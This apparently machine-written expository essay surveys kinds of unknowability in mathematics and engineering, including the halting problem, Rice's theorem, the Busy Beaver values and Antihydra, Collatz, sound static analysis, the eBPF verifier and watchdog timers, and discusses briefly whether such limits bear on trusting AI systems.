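# The Unknowable in Computing and Mathematics, and Whether It Matters for Engineered Systems and AI

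## What "unknowable" can mean

Mathematics, computer science and engineering each contain exact results about what nobody can compute, prove, predict or measure. The best known date from the 1930s. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any workable set of axioms for arithmetic that is free of contradiction leaves some arithmetical statements neither proved nor refuted. Five years later Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement of logic, whether it has a proof. Engineers have since met more physical limits, such as circuits that cannot always settle on 0 or 1 before a deadline, and failure rates too small for any practical test to measure. Some writers conclude from such results that modern machines, including AI systems, rest on uncertainty that no one can remove, and that this limits how far anyone can trust them.

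That conclusion treats several different ideas as one. The claim "we cannot know this" is incomplete without specifying who cannot know it, by what means, and to what accuracy. A courier does not know what a sealed letter contains, but the sender does. Nobody will factor a fifty-digit number in an afternoon with pencil and paper, though a laptop can do it easily. We cannot forecast tomorrow's noon temperature to a thousandth of a degree, but we routinely forecast it to within three degrees.

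In *The Unknown and The Unknowable*, Joseph Traub (1997) insisted that we can prove something unknowable only in mathematics. A scientific question may remain unanswered forever because too little evidence has survived, but nobody can prove that it will. Gödel's and Turing's theorems are about manipulating symbols, and they apply to the physical world only through a model of it. Columbia University's page *The Unknown and the Unknowable* distinguishes two models that a scientist chooses before any such theorem applies, a mathematical model of the phenomenon and a model of computation. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) similarly defines an impossibility theorem as showing that nobody can solve a problem "as described in the claim", so the theorem may no longer apply if the description changes.

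### Algorithms, theories and proofs

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or a machine can follow without using judgement. To prove that no algorithm performs some task, one needs a definition that covers all algorithms. Turing supplied one with the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two working rules. In state 1, on a blank square, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, on a blank square, it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. On an empty tape, it writes 010101… forever.

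Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for any computable problem, some Turing machine computes the answer. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because the everyday sense of "computable" has no exact definition. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so it can compute some functions that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. If a Turing machine is a reasonable model of modern computers, then a proof that no Turing machine can do a task applies to every computer that anyone could build.

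The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. An algorithm must be able to recognise the axioms. A proof in the theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Checking a proof takes no insight, and a computer given unlimited time can generate every proof of the theory one after another. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The most important theory here is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics.

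### Eight kinds of limit

A class of yes/no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, gives the example of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has one (x = 3, y = 2), but no algorithm can determine correctly for every such equation whether a solution exists. A function or an infinite sequence of digits is "uncomputable" if no algorithm can produce all of it. For example, the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest finite run among Turing machines of each size, is uncomputable.

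A single statement is independent of a particular theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. The continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. Older writing often calls such statements "undecidable" too. Poonen notes that current authors mostly reserve that word for classes of questions, since "independent" is adequate for single statements.

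A problem is intractable if an algorithm would solve it, but only with more time or memory than anyone will have. Yanofsky (2016) illustrates this with the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and with the simplest method, checking every route. Ten cities can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, which take a couple of seconds to check. A hundred cities can be visited in about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders, and checking them at a million a second would take 2.9 × 10¹⁴² centuries. Solvers that rule out most routes without checking each one are much faster and have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities, but most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm is fast on every map.

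The remaining kinds come from physics and engineering. Some values are unpredictable because measurements have finite precision. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is doubled repeatedly, with any whole part dropped each time. Each step shifts the binary digits one place to the left, so someone who knows only the first twenty digits of the starting value (about one part in a million) knows nothing about the value after twenty steps. Some questions have no guaranteed answer within a fixed time. A circuit that must report whether a button press came before or after a clock tick can hover between 0 and 1 when the two nearly coincide, which engineers call metastability. Other facts are hidden from one participant in a system. A computer that has sent a message and received no reply cannot tell whether the other computer has crashed or is just slow. Finally, some quantities cannot be measured by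 feasible testing. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a single machine would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed.

| What is unknown | Relative to what | What would remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable: the right answer to every question in an infinite class | Any single algorithm | A narrower class, or permission to answer "don't know" |
| Uncomputable: all values of a function, or all digits of a number | Any single algorithm | A request for finitely many values only |
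| Independent: whether one statement is true | A named theory | Further axioms, which need a justification of their own |
| Intractable: an answer that an algorithm would eventually reach | The time and memory available | A faster algorithm, an easier case, or an approximate answer |
| Unpredictable: the state of a system far ahead | The precision of the measurements | Exact measurement; finer measurement only extends the forecast |
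| Not decidable in a fixed time: which of two close events came first | A deadline | Permission to wait without a deadline |
| Hidden from one participant: what another participant has done | The messages that have arrived so far | A further message, or a guaranteed limit on delays |
| Not measurable by testing: a very small failure rate | The hours of testing anyone can afford | Far more test hours, or evidence of another kind |

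The last column separates limits that look alike. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being who knew the present completely and could therefore predict the future of any physical system. Exact measurement would remove the limit in the fifth row but not the one in the first, and Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have connected a growing number of physical systems to undecidable questions. Yanofsky sorts the limits differently, grouping the undecidable question of whether a program ever stops with faster-than-light travel as two processes that cannot physically exist. This is defensible, but it hides how differently a change in the question would affect the two.

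### A class of questions and the case at hand

No single yes/no question can be undecidable, as Poonen points out, because either a program that prints YES or one that prints NO is correct, even if nobody knows which. The same holds for any finite collection of questions. An appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, explains that ν questions have 2^ν possible sets of answers, a trivial program can print each set, and one of those programs gets every answer right. Undecidability therefore requires an infinite class of questions. It means that every proposed algorithm fails somewhere in the class, either by giving a wrong answer or by never giving one, but an algorithm may still work on the cases somebody cares about. For example, no algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will stop, yet anyone who reads the two rules of the machine that writes 010101…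 can see that it will not.

A problem can likewise be intractable in general but tractable in the cases that occur in practice. Traub's example was protein folding. Theory suggested that the general problem, for arbitrary molecules, is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe means it is intractable, yet real proteins fold in under a second. One explanation he offered is that evolution selected molecules that fold easily, so the hard cases rarely occur in living things.

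When a class of questions is undecidable, any given theory also fails to settle some individual questions in it, provided that a program can list the theory's axioms and the theory never proves a wrong answer about the class. Poonen gives a short argument for this. If the theory settled every question in the class, a computer could generate its proofs one by one until it reached a proof of "yes" or "no". This procedure would decide the whole class, which is impossible. The theory must in fact leave infinitely many questions unsettled, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could add their answers by hand and the program would again decide the class. Applied to Hilbert's tenth problem, and assuming that ZFC proves only truths about whole numbers, the argument yields a specific polynomial equation, which could in principle be written out, that has no whole-number solution although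 ZFC cannot prove that it has none. (If a solution existed, writing it down would be a proof.)

An algorithm may also exist even though nobody can identify it. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example from quantum physics. The setting is a square grid of identical quantum particles that interact with their neighbours. Such a system is frustration-free if one state of the whole grid gives every neighbouring pair its lowest possible energy, and the question is whether this holds for grids of every size. The answer depends on a test whose size is set by d, the dimension of a single particle's state space, which is roughly the number of distinct basic states the particle can take. Shiraishi proves that for each d there is a finite cutoff L(d) such that any system that is frustration-free on a grid of side L(d) is frustration-free on all grids. The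 question is therefore decidable for a fixed d, since one finite test settles it.

Yet Shiraishi also constructs a frustration-free system that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove to be frustration-free. The interactions encode a Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and the system is frustration-free exactly when the search never succeeds. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove that the search will fail. This is compatible with the decidability result because L(d) is uncomputable as a function of d. For this system's particle dimension, ZFC proves that some cutoff exists but cannot prove of any particular number that it is large enough.

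### Ignorance and chance

Engineers who estimate risks make another distinction, between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), which comes from chance. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

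*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure with an average strength of 50 units and a standard deviation of 10. The load on it averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 4. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the structure fails when the load exceeds the strength. The margin between them averages 30, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. Failure therefore begins 2.79 standard deviations below the average margin and has a probability of 0.0027, or roughly 1 in 370. This risk is purely aleatory because it remains even if an engineer knows all four numbers exactly. In practice, engineers estimate those numbers from limited data, which adds epistemic uncertainty about the risk itself. If the true average strength were 45, the probability of failure would be about 1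 in 100.

The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the terms suggest. Li and colleagues treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure, which no amount of data can reduce. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define it by whether the modeller sees a way to reduce it, which seems closer to practice. A designer who has not yet bought any steel beams treats variation among them as chance, but an engineer can reduce the uncertainty about a delivered beam by load-testing it. The mathematical limits fit neither label well. Whether an equation has a whole-number solution does not depend on chance, so uncertainty about it is ignorance, but no measurement can reduce it.

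### The strong and weak forms of the claim

People who connect the unknowable with engineering may mean either of two things. The stronger claim is that engineered systems depend on something nobody can know, so nobody can trust their reliability. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to making this claim about AI in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They say that predicting what AI systems will do, especially systems more intelligent than the people predicting, is a more fundamental problem than alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They write that the prediction problem may be unsolvable, in which case nobody could foresee the results of building artificial general intelligence.

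The strong form starts from the premise that nobody can know some fact and infers that the system should be distrusted. The premise is incomplete without details of who is trying to know the fact, by what methods, and to what accuracy. The inference holds only if the system's working depends on that fact, so a person could accept the premise and still reject the inference.

According to the weak form, every guarantee about an engineered system depends on assumptions and leaves some residual risk, the chance of failure that remains after all planned safeguards. The structure in Li and colleagues' example has a 1 in 370 risk of failure even when the averages and spreads are known perfectly, and that figure assumes that strength and load follow normal distributions. A guarantee about a physical system that assumed nothing and left no chance of failure would refute the weak form. People who accept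 only this form can still ask how large the remaining risk is and which assumption is most likely to fail, and they can expect useful answers. Under the strong form, no answer to those questions would be trustworthy.

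## Programs whose behaviour no algorithm can decide

Most computer users have seen a program that should finish run forever and freeze the screen. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. No such algorithm exists, and this result is one of the best-known impossibility theorems.

Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But if the program is still running after a billion steps, an observer cannot tell from the run alone whether it will stop at the next step or run forever. A tester that always answers would need a method other than running the program, such as analysing its text.

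### The halting problem

Suppose someone has written a perfect tester called `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of a program p and an input x, always finishes, and returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it does not. The text of a program is just a string of characters, so a program can take its own text as input, much as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. A programmer can then use the tester to write a second program:

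```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

This program takes a text p, uses the tester to find out whether p would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if the tester returns "yes, it stops", and stops at once if the tester returns "no, it runs forever", so the tester is wrong either way. The rest of `contrary` is ordinary code, so the false assumption must be that a perfect tester exists.

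The argument also shows how to construct, for any actual tester, a short program about which that tester gives a wrong answer or no answer. The tester's designer can add a special case for that program, but this creates a new tester, for which the same construction produces a new `contrary`.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved a slightly different result. He designed his machines to print the digits of a number forever, so stopping was a fault. *On Computable Numbers* defines a machine as "circular" if it prints only finitely many digits and "circle-free" otherwise. A machine that prints 010101… forever is circle-free. Turing supposed that a tester could pick out the circle-free machines, and used it to design a machine H that works through all machine descriptions in order. H prints the first digit of the first circle-free machine,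 the second digit of the second, and so on. There are infinitely many circle-free machines, so H never runs out of digits and must be circle-free too.

Eventually, H reaches its own description. If H is the thousandth circle-free machine in the list, it must now print the thousandth digit of its own output. To find that digit, H simulates itself, but the simulated H reaches the same point and has to find the same digit. H therefore never prints the digit, so it is circular, which is a contradiction. Later writers restated the argument in terms of halting, and the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.

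### Rice's theorem

A security engineer may care less about whether a program stops than whether it ever outputs a password. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) showed that this question is also undecidable, as is nearly every other question about what programs compute.

The proof is a reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve an old one. Suppose the password is "swordfish", and that a perfect checker can tell whether any given program ever prints it. To find out whether some program M stops on an input x, write a wrapper program with two steps:

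1. Run M on x and discard anything it prints.
2. Print "swordfish".

The wrapper prints the password if M stops on x, and otherwise never reaches that step. We can give the wrapper's text to the checker without running it ourselves, and the checker's answer about the password also tells us whether M stops on x. A perfect password checker would therefore give us a perfect halting tester, which is impossible.

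The same construction works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever and prints nothing lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. (If the silent program has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.) The new wrapper runs M on x, discards the output, and then behaves like G. The wrapper therefore has the property if M stops, and lacks it if M runs forever, because it then behaves like the silent program. A checker for the property would again decide halting.

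This argument needs two conditions. The property must be non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one does not, since otherwise there would be no G to use. It must also be semantic, meaning that if two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, either both have the property or neither does. Rice stated the theorem for sets of whole numbers that a program can list, such as the primes. He wrote that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", meaning that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether the set it lists belongs to the class.

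The theorem covers whether a program computes square roots correctly, whether it gives the same outputs as last year's version, and whether it stops on every input. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as how many lines it has or whether it contains a loop. An algorithm can easily search the text for the word "swordfish", but the search does not determine whether the program will output that word, because a program can assemble it one letter at a time.

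Rice's theorem also doesn't cover running time, although most people would call it part of a program's behaviour. A fast program and a slow one can give identical outputs, so "stops within a thousand steps on input 7" is not a semantic property. An algorithm can decide it by running the program for a thousand steps. Other properties outside the theorem are still undecidable, such as whether a program ever executes its last line. This property is not semantic, since a programmer can add a useless last line without changing any output. It is undecidable because a program can be written to run any program M and then execute one last line, which it reaches only if M halts.

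### What the theorems leave open

Like other undecidability results, the two theorems do not rule out finding the right answer for a particular program. In 2024, for example, an online collaboration finished determining which of about 181 million small Turing machines ever stop. The theorems also do not show how common the difficult programs are.

How much the theorems matter therefore depends on who chooses the program. An app store has to check whatever strangers submit, including programs designed to defeat the check. A company that writes a brake controller has only its own program to verify, and if its tools fail to verify one version, it can write a simpler one.

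Some short programs are nevertheless very hard to settle. This loop starts from a positive whole number n:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    else: n = 3n + 1
```

The Collatz loop halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the values are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, the loop takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Lothar Collatz asked in 1937 whether the loop stops for every positive whole number, and nobody knows. *An Extension of the Collatz Conjecture modulo 2^p + 2^q* (2026) cites a 2025 computation that reportedly confirmed it for all values up to 2^71, or about 2.36 × 10²¹. Checking more values can never prove the conjecture, and it may not refute it even if it is false. A computer would detect a cycle if the values returned to an earlier number, but if they climbed forever,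 it could not tell that run from a long one that eventually stops.

*Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes a theorem by Terence Tao as the strongest analytic result so far on the Collatz conjecture. Tao considered any ceiling that grows without limit as the starting value n grows, however slowly. He proved that, for all but a vanishing share of starting values, the sequence falls below the ceiling at some point. The theorem allows exceptions, and a sequence that falls below the ceiling need not reach 1. The 2026 paper reduces the conjecture to one unproved statement about individual sequences and does not claim a proof.

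ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, lists a newer result in a September 2026 manuscript released by Lech Mazur. The manuscript claims that at least a fixed fraction of starting values reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, where n is the starting value and ln is the natural logarithm. For a number near a million, this is about 145 steps. The number 27 is not among these fast cases, since the formula gives a limit of only 34 steps for it. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, has accepted a formal version, but ProofAtlas lists the acceptance review as still open. The full conjecture remains unresolved.

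Such reviews matter because a proof checker is also a program and can have faults. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean that had no marked gaps but was invalid. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean developers' account as reposted by skybrian, explains that the file exploited a bug in the kernel, the core program that checks every proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of "False", which no sound checker should accept, and the developers released a fix within about an hour of his report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda.

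The Collatz question is a single yes/no question, so it cannot be undecidable. It might be independent of ZFC, though nobody has shown this. Undecidability appears when the rules can vary. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle every question in a broad family of Collatz-like problems. For some much simpler loops, nobody knows whether termination is decidable. *Loop Termination and Generalized Collatz Sequences* (2026) considers loops with one variable and linear constraints on each step. It shows that an algorithm for deciding whether such loops terminate would also determine, for each mapping in a restricted Collatz-like family, whether a conjecture about the values it reaches is true. A complete termination checker for even these loops would therefore require progress on a hard problem in number theory.

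### Machines with finite memory

Turing's machines have an endless tape, but real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them. If a computer is deterministic and receives no outside input, its present state fixes its next one. The state is everything the machine stores, including its position in the program. A machine that stores n bits has 2^n possible states, so if it is still running after 2^n steps, it must have been in some state twice. It will then repeat the same cycle forever, because each state always has the same successor. A tester can therefore simulate the machine for up to 2^n steps and answer "never stops" if it is still running.

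This method is practical only for tiny machines. At a billion steps a second, the tester needs about four seconds for a machine with 32 bits of memory and about 585 years for one with 64 bits. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. Stepping through them all would take more than 10^2449 years, whereas the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. An ordinary laptop has millions of kilobytes of memory.

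Some programs do run for nearly that long before stopping, such as one that uses most of its kilobyte as a counter and steps through every value. Anyone who reads such a program can see that it will stop, so for some programs analysing the text can be far faster than simulation. Deciding whether a machine with a given amount of memory halts is always possible, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that such problems take impractical amounts of time in the worst case, but nobody has proved it.

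A version of the `contrary` argument also applies to finite machines. To run, `contrary` needs enough memory for the tester, its own text and a few more instructions. If a tester for all one-kilobyte machines were small enough, `contrary` would also fit in a kilobyte. The tester would then have to work on `contrary` too, which leads to the same contradiction. A tester therefore cannot be much smaller than the machines it tests.

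Real computers also receive keystrokes and network messages, so returning to an earlier state no longer proves that a machine is stuck. Engineers ask instead whether any sequence of inputs could lead to a bad state. The number of states is still finite, so an exhaustive search would answer this in principle. Tools called model checkers speed up the search by describing large groups of states with a single formula. By 1990 they had handled circuit designs with more than 10²⁰ states, far too many to check one by one.

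### Analyses that may answer "don't know"

A perfect tester would have to handle every program, always give a definite answer, and never be wrong. Engineers can still ensure that no faulty program passes, which matters most, if they give up one of the other requirements. A sound analysis does not always give a definite answer. It raises an alarm whenever it cannot show that a program is safe, so some alarms concern programs that have no fault.

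Astrée is a sound analyser that Patrick Cousot, Radhia Cousot and colleagues began developing in Paris in 2001. It checks C programs for errors such as dividing by zero, exceeding the largest number a variable can hold, or reading past the end of a list. It calculates ranges that are certain to contain the program's values instead of following the exact values. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 5 is between 5 and 15, so this one calculation shows that dividing by x + 5 is safe for every possible x.

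Calculating with ranges loses information, which causes false alarms. Suppose x is between −5 and 5 and the program divides by x·x + 1. The divisor is never less than 1, but a simple range analysis ignores that the two factors are the same number. It therefore places x·x between −25 and 25 and the divisor between −24 and 26. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero.

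Loops might also keep the analysis from ever finishing. If a counter starts at 0 and increases by one in each round, its range grows from 0–0 to 0–1 to 0–2, and so on. The analyser therefore jumps to a much wider range after a few rounds, which guarantees that the analysis ends but can cause more false alarms.

Astrée's developers reported that the analyser they started from raised about 1,200 false alarms on a large flight-control program, and that their improvements cut these to 11 or fewer. Some improvements were specific to this kind of software, which contains digital filters that smooth a sensor's readings by combining each new reading with earlier results. Simple ranges for these results can grow without limit, so the developers added elliptical regions that stay bounded. In November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, and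 raised no alarms.

This result proved that the program was free of the errors Astrée looks for, provided that Astrée was correct and the aircraft's computers executed C as it assumed. It did not show that the software flew the aircraft correctly. Eliminating false alarms had taken years of work on one family of programs. Those programs did not use recursion (procedures that call themselves) or request extra memory while running, two features that are common in ordinary software and make analysis harder.

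### Restricted languages

Another approach is to accept only programs that are easy to check. The kernel of the Linux operating system has access to all of a computer's memory, and a crash there can stop the whole machine. Linux's eBPF system nevertheless lets administrators load small programs into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Before such a program runs, a verifier traces its possible paths and tracks what each variable may contain. The kernel loads the program only if the verifier can establish that every path ends and every memory access is permitted.

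Until 2019 the verifier rejected all loops, so every program it accepted was certain to stop. Programmers who wanted to repeat an instruction ten times had to get the compiler to write it out ten times. The verifier now accepts loops that it can trace to their end, but it rejects a program if checking it means processing more than a million instructions across all paths. It would reject the Collatz loop for an unknown starting value because it could not trace every case to an end.

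The verifier also rejects some harmless programs. Twenty yes/no choices in a row create 2²⁰ paths, slightly more than a million. The verifier can skip a path if it reaches a situation it has already found safe, but a program with many branches may still exceed the limit. Programmers must then simplify the program or split it into parts. The verifier also rejects a program that reads from a network packet without first checking where the packet ends, even if the programmer has good reason to believe the packet is long enough.

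The guarantee also depends on the verifier being correct. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it miscalculated the ranges of some 32-bit values. He used this error at the hacking contest Pwn2Own to take full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. As with the Lean bug, the fault was in the checking program and was unrelated to the undecidability of the halting problem.

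### Time limits

A watchdog timer makes it unnecessary to predict whether a program will stop. It is a counter, often in separate hardware, that runs down towards zero. A working program resets it regularly. If the program gets stuck and the counter reaches zero, the watchdog restarts the machine. This requires only a clock, which is enough to check whether any program has responded within a fixed time, such as two seconds.

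NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft used a check of this kind after it landed in July 1997. Every eighth of a second, one task on its computer checked whether another, which distributed data from the spacecraft's instruments and other equipment, had finished its work. If it had not, the computer restarted. A few days into the mission, the computer began restarting repeatedly. A low-priority weather task sometimes held a shared resource that the data task needed. Medium-priority tasks then interrupted the weather task before it could release the resource, so the data task missed its deadline. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and sent up a change that temporarily raised the priority of any task holding up a higher-priority one.

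The restarts kept the spacecraft working until the engineers found the cause, but each one ended the activities that controllers had scheduled, according to Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team. Data already in memory survived, but the rest of the day's work had to wait until the next day.

A watchdog cannot tell a stuck program from a slow one, so its designer has to choose which mistake to risk. A short limit interrupts programs that would have finished, while a long limit leaves a stuck machine out of action for longer. A watchdog can also miss a fault if the program is stuck in a loop that contains the instruction to reset the watchdog. Designers reduce this risk by allowing the reset only after every important task has reported progress, and some watchdogs also restart the machine if a reset comes too early.

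## Numbers that are defined exactly and cannot be computed

The designer of a watchdog timer has to guess how long a working program might need. For programs of a given size, the best possible guess is the longest time that any of them runs before stopping. Anyone who knew that time could solve the halting problem for those programs by running each one for that long and checking whether it had stopped. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó used this idea to define what researchers now call the Busy Beaver function.

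### The Busy Beaver function

BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two tape symbols, 0 and 1, can take before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape, which has a 0 in every square. The definition excludes the machines that run forever. In many papers it is written S(n).

There are finitely many machines of each size. A machine's table has 2n entries, and each entry either stops the machine or contains one of 4n combinations of symbol, direction and next state. Michel (2017), in *The Busy Beaver Competition*, therefore counts (4n + 1)^(2n) machines, or 6,561 for n = 2. The following two-state machine runs as long as any that stops:

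| | Scans 0 | Scans 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| State B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, stop |

The longest-running two-state machine that halts stops on its sixth step with four 1s on the tape, so BB(2) = 6. The next two values are BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107.

The Busy Beaver function BB(n) is uncomputable, because a routine that returned its value for every n could be used to decide the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether an n-state machine ever stops on a blank tape, a programmer would run it for BB(n) steps. If it were still running after that, it would have outlasted every n-state machine that stops, so it would run forever. The method also covers a program with an input, because extra states can write the input on the tape first.

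An overestimate would work just as well, since running a machine for longer than necessary doesn't change the result. So no computable function can be at least as large as BB(n) for every n. Michel gives the stronger result that BB(n) exceeds any computable function for all sufficiently large n.

### The fifth value

The function is uncomputable, but researchers can still work out individual values. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for BB(4) seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this to be the longest run. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin founded in 2022, proved it in 2024.

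*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are 16,679,880,978,201 possible five-state tables, but many differ only in the names of the states or in entries the machine never uses. The proof's enumeration avoids most of this duplication. It starts with an almost empty table, runs the machine until it needs a missing entry, then makes a separate copy for each way of filling that entry in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

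The proof then applies a series of "deciders" to each machine. Each decider is an algorithm that recognises one kind of behaviour and leaves any machine it cannot settle to the next decider. The first looks for machines that stop or fall into a simple loop. It settled 175,373,810 machines, about 97%, according to *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). Most of the others work like the program analyser Astrée. They calculate a set of situations that is certain to include every situation the machine reaches. If the machine does not stop in any of these situations, and no step leads out of the set, it runs forever.

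Thirteen machines needed individual proofs because none of the deciders worked on them. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

A contributor known only as mxdys formalized the whole argument in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. Coq checked the enumeration and the decision on every machine, so readers don't have to trust the programs that produced them. Brady's 1983 proof gave much less assurance, because he had examined the last machines by reading long printouts and reported that he was satisfied none would stop. The new work also confirmed his value of 107.

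The BB(5) result still depends on Coq being correct, but a second checker, Lean, has since accepted the proof. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate the proof into Lean, except for the parts about Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), records that the last remaining part was translated on 25 July.

The champion machine runs a short calculation resembling the Collatz loop, which Brubaker describes in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. It starts with x = 0 and divides x by 3 at each step. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3, and if the remainder is 1, with (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, it stops. The values run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on, and the fifteenth, 12,284, is the first to leave a remainder of 2. If the remainders were random, a run this long would happen about once in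 290 attempts.

### The sixth value and Antihydra

Nobody knows BB(6), and even the best known lower bound is too large to write in ordinary notation. Mathematicians write such numbers with tetration, which is repeated exponentiation. For example, 2↑↑4 is a tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), which equals 65,536. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that stops after more than 2↑↑(2↑↑65,536) steps. This bound is a tower of 2s whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 2s. The previous record, set nine days earlier, was a tower of about ten million 10s. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* estimates that this earlier tower would be about 25 miles long in 12-point type.

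A longer run may still turn up. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 1,303 undecided machines as of 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one. Anyone who wants to prove the value of BB(6) has to settle all of them, including the machine that researchers call Antihydra. It does the following:

```
x = 8, c = 0
while c is not -1:
    if x is even: c = c + 2, x = 3x / 2
    else: c = c - 1, x = (3x - 1) / 2
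```

The values of x are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. The counter c goes up by 2 for each even value and down by 1 for each odd value, so the machine stops only if the number of odd values ever exceeds twice the number of even values.

Antihydra almost certainly never stops. Suppose even and odd values came up like heads and tails, so that the counter was equally likely to rise by 2 or fall by 1 at each step. Let r be the chance that the counter ever falls to one below its present value. It either does so at the next step or rises by 2 and then has to fall by 1 three times, which has a chance of r³. Therefore r = ½ + ½r³, which gives r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The machine stops only if the counter reaches −1. From n, the counter has to fall by 1 n + 1 times to get there, which has a chance of r^(n+1). BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports that the counter stood above 2³⁷ after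 a simulation of 2³⁸ steps, about 275 billion. If the coin-toss assumption held, the chance of the machine ever stopping would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28.7 billion.

This probability argument is not a proof, because the sequence isn't random and each value follows exactly from the starting value of 8. Nobody can rule out that odd values eventually predominate. Researchers use John Conway's word "probviously" when a probability argument makes an answer seem obvious but no proof exists.

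Brubaker points out that Antihydra does not quite encode the Collatz conjecture, although some writers say it does. The conjecture is about every starting value, whereas the question about Antihydra concerns only one, and nobody has shown that answering either would settle the other. They are hard for similar reasons. A proof of either seems to require some control over how odd and even values alternate, and mathematicians have no method for that.

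Antihydra is a Cryptid. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* defines these as machines that follow a fairly simple rule, but whose result can't be worked out without solving a problem mathematicians consider hard, a definition which the page notes is partly subjective. Some six-state Cryptids probably do stop, so a proof of BB(6) may also have to establish how long they run.

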